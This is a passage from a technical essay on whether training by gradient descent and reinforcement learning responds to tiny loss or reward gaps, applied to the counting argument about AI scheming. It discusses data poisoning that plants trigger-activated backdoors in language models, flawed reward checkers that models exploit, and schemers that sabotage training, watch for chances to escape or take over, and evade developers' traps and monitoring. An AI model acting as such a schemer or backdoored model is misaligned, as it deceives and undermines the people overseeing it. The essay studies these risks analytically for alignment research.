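The loss can stay flat for a long time even without noise. Barak and colleagues also analyse an idealized network that multiplies k weighted sums together. They prove that when k is at least 3, the error rate under noiseless gradient descent stays above 49% for nearly all of the training time. With k = 3 and equal relevant weights, each of these weights grows at a rate proportional to its square. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, and the first takes half the time the weight would take to reach infinity. In the experiments, the largest change in any weight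 also grew steadily while the loss was flat.

### The information exponent

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) proves a general law for weak initial slopes. The learner must find an unknown direction in d dimensions, using each example once. The average loss depends only on the overlap m between the learner's current direction and the right one, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. A random start has an overlap of about 1/√d.

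Near m = 0, the loss is a constant minus a multiple of m^k, where k is the information exponent. The slope is proportional to m^(k−1), which is about d^(−(k−1)/2) at the start. Substituting this slope for g in the threshold (σ/g)² gives d^(k−1) examples.

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that for k ≥ 3, SGD needs about this many examples, apart from logarithmic factors. With far fewer, the overlap stays close to zero. SGD needs about d examples for k = 1 and about d ln d for k = 2. In 1,000 dimensions, that is about a thousand examples for k = 1, a million for k = 3 and a billion for k = 4. Once the overlap is substantial, the number of examples SGD needs to finish is at most proportional to d, so for k ≥ 2 it uses nearly all its data on the initial search.

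An ideal learner can need only about d examples, because the direction has d unknown coordinates. SGD therefore uses evidence inefficiently here, but it does much better than a random search. In 1,000 dimensions, fewer than one direction in 10^60 has an overlap above one half with the right one. Those odds are far longer than a prior ratio of 2^100. With k = 3, SGD still overcomes them with about a million examples, because the slope leads towards the rare solutions.

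The theorem covers only SGD that uses each example once, and later results show that training can succeed with fewer examples when it reuses them. Barak and colleagues used weight decay and trained networks for many passes over far fewer than n^k examples of a sparse parity. The networks memorized the examples first and learned the rule only after a long delay, a pattern known as grokking.

In both problems, only the initial slope is weak. A network that learns the parity goes from guessing to certainty, which lowers its loss by 0.69 nats per example. The final advantage would be tiny too if the label matched the product of the four signs only 50.07% of the time, since knowing the right set would then lower the loss by 10^-6 nats per example.

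An exact Bayesian who starts with equal probabilities for all 31,465 sets now needs about 10 million examples to reach even odds on the right one. The gradient signal is about 700 times weaker than before, so the threshold for SGD rises from 30,000 examples to about 15 billion. Both data requirements grow in proportion to 1/δ. SGD needs over a thousand times as much data, but it still responds to any gap, however small. This calculation assumes a learning rate low enough for the signal to accumulate. Barak and colleagues report that their results tolerate some randomly flipped labels, but the labels here would be almost entirely random.

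### A near-constant number of documents

Language models can learn from very rare examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to implant an unwanted behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. They added documents designed for this purpose to the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but did not work with 100.

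The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter model. The behaviour appeared at similar stages of training in models of different sizes. In fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues again found that the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

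These shares imply a rough average loss gap. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. If learning the behaviour lowers the loss by 1 nat on each of these tokens, it lowers the average loss over all training tokens by about 35 × 10^-6 nats per token for the smallest model and 1.6 × 10^-6 for the largest. SGD therefore learned a behaviour with an average advantage close to 10^-6 nats per token, and making that average 22 times smaller had little effect.

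### Concentrated and evenly spread gaps

This result doesn't show that SGD would respond to every gap of 10^-6 nats, because the advantage was concentrated in a few distinctive documents. Exact Bayesian updating depends only on the total, which is 420,000 nats at every model size under the same assumption. SGD's response also depends on how much the other examples disturb the parameters involved.

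Suppose that a fraction f of the examples pull the parameters along some path with slope G, while the others have no effect in that direction. The average slope is g = fG. The variance of a single example's gradient is about fG², so the threshold becomes

(σ/g)² = fG² / (f²G²) = 1/f

On average, one in every 1/f examples is distinctive. Adding ordinary data lowers f and raises the total number of examples needed, but not the number of distinctive examples needed.

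If the same average slope comes from all the examples, each one may also push the parameters along the path for unrelated reasons. Those pushes determine σ, and they don't shrink when the gap does. The table compares the thresholds for an average slope of 10^-6.

| Where the slope comes from | Noise per example (σ) | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One example in a million, with slope 1 | 0.001 | 1 million |
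| All examples, with typical unrelated pushes of 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 million |
| All examples, with typical unrelated pushes of 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 billion |

Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it is too simple to predict the figure of 250. One distinctive example may reveal the direction of a slope without moving the parameters far enough to change the model's behaviour. The explanation fits their finding that further training on ordinary text weakened a second planted behaviour only slowly, which would happen if ordinary text disturbed the relevant parameters a little.

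### Small costs in the loss

A direct test would give one of two solutions a small advantage on every example, then reduce the advantage until SGD no longer favored that solution. A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that does this. The closest work on the loss uses very small networks.

In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a linear network with two matrices to reproduce its input, using labels with random noise. Any two matrices that undo each other solve the task equally well, so SGD can move among these solutions without raising the average loss. These solutions differ only in Xu and colleagues' penalty on noisy gradients. When the noise is equal in every output, the penalty is lowest if both matrices only rotate or reflect their input.

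SGD did end close to such solutions, although the differences in the penalty are tiny. At these settings, stretching the input by 10% in one direction raises the penalty by about 0.0002, while the loss varies from batch to batch by about 0.7. SGD had two million steps and a path along which the loss was level, so it could respond to differences in this effective penalty thousands of times smaller than the variation in loss between batches.

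Arditi and colleagues also added weight decay, a small, fixed penalty for moving away from the simplest solution, in which neither matrix changes the input. When the label noise was uneven, gradient noise pushed the matrices toward some stretching and weight decay pushed against it. SGD settled at a balance between the two that closely matched the theory at each strength of weight decay. For weak weight decay, the formula predicts a shift proportional to the strength of the decay divided by η/B. Halving the penalty therefore halves its effect, with no cut-off below which the effect disappears, but the penalty acts against a noise effect that is proportional to η/B.

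These networks are linear and have only 16 inputs, and the theory doesn't prove that SGD must reach the predicted solutions. The results of some experiments with more complicated noise also didn't match the theory. Since the compromise is between neighbouring solutions on one continuous path, the experiment doesn't show how SGD would choose between two separate solutions.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how corrupting a share ε of a language model's training tokens affects its predictions on clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to a power of ε. They prove that near an ordinary smooth minimum, a small corrupted share moves the best parameters by an amount proportional to ε, so the loss on clean text rises as ε². The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare examples with very large effects.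 Under a power law, the effect shrinks gradually as ε falls, with no threshold below which it disappears. But they used larger shares than studies of targeted attacks do, and measured overall damage, not a choice between two solutions.

### Small gaps in reward

Researchers have varied a uniform gap directly in reinforcement learning. Developers often train language models on mathematics or programming problems by having a program check each answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. A checker that makes random mistakes gives right answers a reward of 1 with one probability and wrong answers a reward of 1 with another. The difference, J, is the average reward gap between right and wrong answers.

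Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this situation for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that compares several answers to the same problem. In their simplest model, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

−η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The log odds therefore change in proportion to (J/σ)p(1 − p), as they do under plain gradient descent in the gate between two solutions, with J/σ in place of δ. Any positive J eventually leads to right answers, and a smaller J only makes learning slower. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate".

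They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on about 10,000 programming problems with deliberately unreliable rewards. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs after 1,410 steps.

| Reward gap J | Wrong answers rewarded | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
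| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The models improved at every positive gap tested, but more slowly at smaller gaps. The models trained on small gaps were still behind when the runs ended, so the runs don't show that all the models would reach the same accuracy. The smallest positive gap was 0.3, 300,000 times as large as 10^-6.

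The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly large. In log odds, accuracy moved about eight times as far as with a perfect checker, although the reward gap was only a tenth as large. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have begun to write answers longer than the length limit, which receive no reward even if they are right. That would have pushed the real gap further below zero, so this run probably doesn't measure how strongly the model responds to a gap of 0.1.

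Other experiments show that the average gap alone doesn't determine the outcome. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a mathematics experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, leaving an average gap of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% accuracy, against 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although its average gap was twice as large. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), corrupting up to 20% of the rewards changed the average reward of Qwen3 8B by less than one percentage point, but the test had only 90 problems and the confidence intervals include larger losses.

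Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which the checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing a certain word. The harm was related to the product of the extra reward for using the word and how often the model used it at the start. When the word was "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. As in the gate, both initial frequency and advantage matter, and rewards cannot reinforce a behaviour so rare that the model never produces it.

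A penalty on the length of answers is closer to the small disadvantage of extra reasoning that Carlsmith describes. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) varied the strength of such a penalty and found that answers became gradually longer as the penalty weakened. But the strengths it discusses, such as 1.0 and 0.33, are far too large to show what happens near 10^-6.

GRPO can also amplify very small differences in reward, because it divides each answer's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight answers to a question are right, but four of them lose 0.001 for being too long. The average reward is 0.9995 and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so the short answers score +1 and the long ones −1, the same scores that four right and four wrong answers would receive. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, the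 length penalty has almost no effect on the scores. A tiny, steady penalty can therefore strongly influence training on questions that the model always answers correctly. This amplification stops when the difference is no larger than the small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation, and it doesn't occur in versions of GRPO without the division.

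## Small costs of scheming against a large prior ratio

Carlsmith describes scheming as using a share of computation, ten reasoning steps out of 10,000, but the formulas for SGD and Bayesian updating require a loss gap in nats. A scaling law can convert this share into a loss gap, which is about 150 times the 10^-6 nats used in most earlier examples. The larger gap changes some of the conclusions.

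### From computation to a loss gap

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its training resources. In a common form, the loss L has an irreducible part E, which remains however large the model is because text is partly unpredictable, and a reducible part that shrinks as a power of the training compute C:

L = E + A × C^(−a)

If C falls by a small fraction f, the reducible part grows by a fraction of about a × f. The loss gap is therefore

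δ ≈ a × f × (L − E)

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents, including about 0.154 for the reducible loss when parameters and training tokens grow in proportion (Chinchilla scaling). With that exponent, a reducible loss of one nat and f = 0.001, the gap is 1.5 × 10^-4 nats per token. Exact Bayesian updating would then overcome a prior ratio of 2^100 after about 450,000 tokens, less than half of a one-million-token batch. If the trend that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted is in nats per token, OpenAI's base models have improved by the size of this gap every nine hours since February 2026.

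Fits to the total loss give a lower exponent, about 0.048 in the same survey. With that exponent and a total loss of two nats, the gap is about 10^-4 nats and the break-even point is about 720,000 tokens. The two kinds of exponent aren't interchangeable, since *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the losses of six Pythia models and found that leaving out the irreducible loss changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. An error of that size would matter little here, because even ten million tokens is a tiny part of a modern training run.

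The 0.1% itself is much less certain. A chain of ten steps may occupy only a few units in each layer and leave the rest free to work on the task at the same time. Carlsmith acknowledges this possibility, and adds that a model with some form of memory might not have to decide again on every input. If it reconsidered only once every 1,000 tokens, the gap would fall to 1.5 × 10^-7 nats, and exact updating would need 450 million tokens. The scaling law also describes a model with less training compute, while a schemer uses up part of its capacity on every input. This difference is minor, because at the best split between model size and data, a small cut to either raises the loss by the same amount.

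A schemer also has an advantage, because its goal can be simpler. Carlsmith estimates that this would save at most a millionth of the parameters in a model with a trillion of them. By the same formula, that saving would lower the loss by up to 1.5 × 10^-7 nats per token. This maximum is a thousand times smaller than the full penalty for the reasoning, but equal to the penalty for a model that reconsiders once every 1,000 tokens. If the model reasoned slightly less often than that, the schemer would have the lower loss, and more training would favor it.

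Other parts of scheming may be harder to do without losing much reward. Carlsmith distinguishes the decision to do well in training from the repeated checks on whether the time has come to escape or take over. Those checks could take a lot of reasoning if developers set traps and monitor the model closely. Some schemers might also sabotage their work during training, which would directly lower their reward. Developers could increase schemers' disadvantage by putting models under time pressure. If a network had only 1,000 sequential steps per input, the same ten steps would use 1% of them and the gap would be ten times as large, though the model would probably also be less capable.

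### Ratios as large as local volumes allow

The prior ratio could be far larger than 2^100, which was only an illustration. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that Pythia 31M's local log-volume is about −830 million nats, or −27 nats per parameter. Over the 300 billion tokens used to train the Pythia models, a gap of 1.5 × 10^-4 nats per token provides 46 million nats of evidence, enough to offset a difference of about 6% between two solutions' log-volumes.

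The margin may be narrower for larger models. If the figure of 27 nats per parameter also held for a model with 70 billion parameters, its log-volume would be about 1.9 trillion nats. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens would provide 216 million nats of evidence, so a difference of one part in 9,000 between the log-volumes would cancel it. Nobody has measured local volumes at that scale, and the figure for the small model is uncertain.

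Carlsmith's estimate for the simpler goal suggests that a saving that barely affects the loss could produce such a difference in the prior. A millionth of a trillion parameters is a million parameters. If a non-schemer needs particular values for a million parameters that a schemer can leave free, and fixing each one reduces log-volume by 27 nats, the prior favors the schemer by 27 million nats. Exact updating at the full gap would need about 175 billion tokens to overcome that, or 6.5 billion at one nat per parameter.

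Non-schemers could also have the larger volume. The circuits for a schemer's extra reasoning need particular parameter values too, and they might use more parameters than the schemer's simpler goal saves. Without measuring both, one can't tell which class has the larger volume, let alone by how much.

### The same gap when evidence saturates

In equilibrium at temperature T, the gap δ contributes δ/T nats, however long training lasts. The table compares the evidence against the schemer under exact updating on 1.4 trillion tokens and at two temperatures. The first temperature, 5 × 10^-9 nats, comes from the worked example with a million parameters. The second, 10^-6, comes from using the noise scale that Aach and colleagues measured late in training, about a million tokens, as the effective sample size.

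| How often the schemer pays the cost | Loss gap (nats) | Exact updating | T = 5 × 10^-9 | T = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every token | 1.5 × 10^-4 | 216 million nats | 31,000 nats | 154 nats |
| On one token in 1,000 | 1.5 × 10^-7 | 216,000 nats | 31 nats | 0.15 nats |

Overcoming a prior ratio of 2^100 takes 69.3 nats of evidence. The full cost of scheming produces enough evidence even when evidence saturates. The thousandfold smaller cost produces more than enough under exact updating, but too little at both temperatures. Saturation would therefore matter for a schemer that has learned to reason at the smaller cost. Against a prior advantage of millions of nats, neither cost would produce enough evidence at these temperatures.

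The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of solution are alike in every other respect. In the worked example, a 6% difference in curvature across all directions changes the log-volume by about as much as the full gap does. A 6% difference in gradient variance would also offset the gap, through the penalty on noisy gradients that Xu and colleagues studied. There is no obvious reason for a schemer and a non-schemer to match that closely.

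### The same gap across a barrier

A larger gap doesn't make a barrier easier to cross, because the crossing time depends on the barrier's height and not on the depth of the well beyond it. Suppose a run has a million steps, a learning rate of 0.1 and curvatures of 1. SGD typically crosses barriers of up to 9.7 T in such a run, but the gap has to exceed 69.3 T to outweigh a prior ratio of 2^100. SGD can therefore cross the barrier to a gap that just outweighs the ratio only if the barrier is lower than about a seventh of the gap, or 2 × 10^-5 nats. A barrier reaches that height if the network has to pass through a state where its loss is one nat higher on one token in every 50,000.

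Whether SGD would meet such a barrier depends on how a schemer could turn into a non-schemer. Carlsmith suggests that training might hard-code the conclusion "do well in training" and then remove the goals that first led to it. The loss could fall steadily as the unnecessary reasoning disappeared if the model performed equally well at each stage, but it would rise first if removing one step broke the rest of the reasoning before anything replaced it.

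Training could also strengthen a direct drive to do the task while the scheming circuits remained. This resembles the gate between two solutions, where plain gradient descent barely strengthens a solution that the network hardly uses. At the full gap, with η = 1 and starting odds of 1,000 to 1 against it, the direct drive would reach even odds after about 6.6 million single-example steps. With starting odds of 2^100 to 1, it would need about 10^34 steps.

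### A reward gap that counts once

Writers on scheming mostly have in mind models that pursue goals, which developers train with reinforcement learning after pretraining. A reward isn't a log-probability, so a reward gap needs a conversion factor before one can compare it with a prior ratio. One common training method supplies such a factor by penalizing the model for departing from its starting point. It maximizes

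average reward − β × KL(π, π0)

Here π0 is the starting model's distribution over outputs and π is the trained model's. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π0) over the trained model's outputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. This requires r − β ln(π/π0) to be the same for every output, where r is the output's reward, and so

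π(x) ∝ π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimal policy of KL-penalized RL as a Bayesian posterior. The starting model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence, where r is the reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. This posterior does not depend on the number of training steps. If two outputs differ in reward by 0.001 and β is 0.01, the difference contributes 0.1 nats of evidence, and further training only brings the model closer to that result. Overcoming a prior ratio of 2^100 with the same reward difference requires β to be below about 0.000014.

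*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same formula for strategies, each of which covers many outputs. It also gives a condition for the best strategy to end up with almost all the probability. If that strategy starts at a probability of 2^-100, it needs a reward advantage of at least 73.9 β to reach 99%.

The formula describes a distribution over outputs, but the counting argument is about networks or goals. Before reinforcement learning begins, there is only one network, and π0 is the probabilities it gives to different texts. If that network writes scheming reasoning in one answer out of 1,000, the prior odds are about 1,000 to 1 against that behaviour, however many schemer-like goals are possible. If a schemer and a non-schemer would write the same text in training, they receive the same reward and penalty, so the formula can't favour either one.

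*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a way to compare two networks when neither can reach the ideal distribution and rewards are 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest. The network closer to the ideal is the one with the higher value of its share of valid outputs divided by β, minus its KL divergence from the starting model. If one network's divergence is 100 nats larger but its share of valid outputs is 0.1 percentage points higher, it is closer to the ideal when β is below 10^-5. The comparison depends on how each network behaves, not on how many networks behave that way, though that number can still affect which network SGD finds.

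Real training often departs from this picture. Developers may stop a run early instead of adding a KL penalty, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes early stopping as an implicit penalty that has similar effects in practice but probably doesn't preserve the Bayesian result exactly. Korbak and colleagues note that their account doesn't explain why the average reward in earlier experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. A network of the given size may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution.

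Some developers periodically replace the reference model in the KL penalty during long training runs, as *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes. If each stage reached its optimum, every reset would let the same reward gap count again. In the example with 0.1 nats per stage, overcoming a ratio of 2^100 would take 693 stages. With enough resets, reinforcement learning would accumulate evidence somewhat as Bayes' rule does, with one stage taking the place of many examples.

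### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all probability on the highest-reward outputs. Korbak and colleagues point out that this happens even if the model explores perfectly, so any reward gap, however small, eventually decides the outcome. How long this takes depends on how training changes the odds.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this for plain gradient ascent on softmax scores. They prove that the log odds of outcome 1 over outcome 2 change at the rate

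p1 × a1 − p2 × a2

where p is an outcome's probability and a is the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Their abstract describes the log odds as changing in proportion to the reward difference, which would match Bayes' rule, but the theorem also weights each outcome by its own probability. With only two outcomes, the rate is 2p(1 − p)δ, the same as in the gate apart from the factor of two.

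When there is a third outcome, as in the three-action example of Mei and colleagues, the more common of two good outcomes can become even more common relative to the other, even if it earns slightly less. Suppose that two strategies have probabilities of 60% and 20% and both earn a reward of 1, while the remaining 20% of attempts fail and earn nothing. The average reward is 0.8, so both strategies have an advantage of 0.2, and the log odds move towards the common one at a rate of 0.08. Lowering the common strategy's reward by 0.001 reduces that rate by less than half a percent. As long as the model still fails fairly often, this kind of training therefore strengthens an initial preference much faster than a small reduction in reward can weaken it. Once failures become rare, the reduction matters more, but the ratio it has to reverse may be larger by then.

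Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train a model to choose points on a grid with four equally rewarding regions, and it ended up choosing almost entirely from one region. They propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. Under that rule, two strategies with rewards of 0.999 and 1 would end with almost equal probabilities whatever their prior odds, so a small reward penalty for scheming would have almost no effect.

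### What to count

All these calculations take the prior ratio as given, but the main public dispute about the counting argument is over whether any such ratio exists. In an essay for the blog AI Optimists, Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument depends on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities, as in Bertrand's paradox. Counting a die's six faces gives each a probability of one sixth, but counting all the orientations in which the die could come to rest implies that it will often balance on an edge or a corner.

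One way to limit the principle is to apply it only to whatever explains everything else. Goals would qualify if a network had a separate slot for a goal and a general engine for achieving whatever was in it. Belrose and Pope think SGD is unlikely to build such a network, because that flexibility takes a lot of resources and specialized circuits do better on the training tasks. In their view, a goal is a summary of how a system behaves, so we learn nothing about training by counting the goals that fit the same behaviour.

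They also argue that SGD has biases that make scheming less likely. It tends to find functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can now take power. Long chains of reasoning may also be hard for deep networks, which in some respects work like collections of shallower ones. These arguments don't require SGD to accumulate evidence from a small gap, but they do require its biases among networks with equal loss to be strong and to apply to goals much as they do to memorizing data.

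Carlsmith treats his hazy version of the counting argument more as a reason to be agnostic about what SGD prefers than as a reason for confidence. In reply to Belrose and Pope, he extended his restaurant example. Suppose someone visits a city with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses and goes golfing. This shows that counting cinemas was a poor guide, but it hardly reveals where the person will eat. Similarly, networks' ability to generalize shows that SGD has preferences, but not that those preferences count against schemers. If SGD prefers simple functions, for instance, that might favor schemers. He agreed that direct evidence about SGD's preferences would quickly outweigh any count.

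Carlsmith's agnosticism depends on there being no known pressure that strongly favors one of the two classes. A steady loss gap of 1.5 × 10^-4 nats would be such a pressure if SGD accumulated evidence roughly as an exact Bayesian would. His position is therefore easier to defend if the true gap is much smaller, if the accumulated evidence levels off, or if training settles the outcome before the gap has had time to affect it.

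Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected that Belrose and Pope had criticized the wrong counting argument. His version counts algorithms instead of functions, for example by writing them as strings of bits. An algorithm that fixes k bits and leaves the rest free then has a prior probability of 2^-k, so algorithms that need fewer fixed bits are more probable. Belrose replied that this describes an idealized learner that nobody can build, and that nothing shows that SGD shares its prior. Belrose suggested starting from the Gaussian process that describes very wide random networks, the same kind of prior that Mingard and colleagues compared with SGD. Hubinger welcomed that kind of count but said it is hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception.

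There is therefore a measurement that both sides of the disagreement would accept, but nobody has made it. Even if a count of algorithms favored schemers, it would decide the outcome of a long run only if the loss gap were close to zero or SGD stopped accumulating it, because a hundred bits of extra length are worth only 69.3 nats.

### Selection combined with a prior

The behavioral selection model (December 2025) combines a prior with an account of how training changes it. The model treats an AI's behavior as the result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that influence what the AI does. A pattern gains influence when the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. To estimate how strongly training favors a motivation, one draws a causal diagram and asks how much acting on that motivation would cause it to persist.

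In the basic model, selection favors three kinds of motivation equally. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer wants something it can get only if it keeps its influence after training. The third kind is a combination of narrower drives, such as passing test cases and pleasing the user, that together earn full reward. Which kind training produces therefore depends on the prior, which includes habits from pretraining, simplicity, speed and the number of goals of each kind.

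In this model, combining the prior with selection is loosely like Bayesian inference, so a prediction should follow the posterior rather than just the motivation that selection favors most. The comparison is inexact because only some parts of the prior fade as selection continues. A network may lose habits from pretraining, for example, but a preference for dropping unused circuits continues to act.

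Carlsmith's analysis raises a related question about speed. A schemer's extra reasoning could lower its reward, or SGD could prefer faster computations even when the reward is the same. Lower reward creates a selection pressure that can build up with every update, while a direct preference for speed may belong in the prior ratio and count only once. A commenter on the behavioral selection model argued that speed should matter only through reward. The reply was that a network's fixed depth also limits how much sequential reasoning it can do, whatever the reward.

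When scheming lowers reward only slightly, the model holds only if SGD responds to such small differences and leaves the prior odds unchanged where rewards are equal. Gradient noise could violate the second condition by moving networks towards roomier or more balanced regions of parameter space without changing their outputs. A 2026 clarification adds that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives, which could be the main influence on them. If so, the odds at the end of training wouldn't determine what the AI wants later.

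A related toy model makes the dynamics explicit for reward-seeking. On each task, the AI reasons about the reward with probability p and then earns s on average. Otherwise it relies on local skills, habits that work on that task, and earns l. Its expected reward is

p × s + (1 − p) × l

The model uses a sigmoid for each of the three quantities, as the gate does for p. Under plain gradient ascent, the log odds of reward-seeking rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(s − l), while local skills improve at a rate proportional to (1 − p). If reward-seeking starts at one in a million, with s = 0.9 and l = 0.5, local skills close the gap before those log odds have risen by 0.00001. A rare pattern can thus lose its advantage because the common one improves, even without noise or a barrier.

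The result changes if reward-seeking carries over between tasks and local skills don't. Training on many tasks then repeatedly strengthens reward-seeking, while each local skill has to develop separately. In simulations with up to 10,000 tasks, reward-seeking took over once the number of tasks passed a threshold, which was higher when reward-seeking started out rarer. Scheming also gives a model a general reason to do well on unfamiliar tasks, so it could benefit in the same way, and that benefit might outweigh a 0.1% disadvantage.

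The toy model assumes that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking and that gains on different tasks simply add up. No experiment has yet tested these assumptions. In one proposed test, researchers would train small language models and measure, or perhaps set, the starting probability, the difference in skill and the amount of transfer. To test scheming, they would also have to track whether the disadvantage from the extra reasoning stays constant. If practice reduces that disadvantage, δ shrinks during training, and the evidence against the schemer grows more slowly than nδ even for an exact Bayesian.
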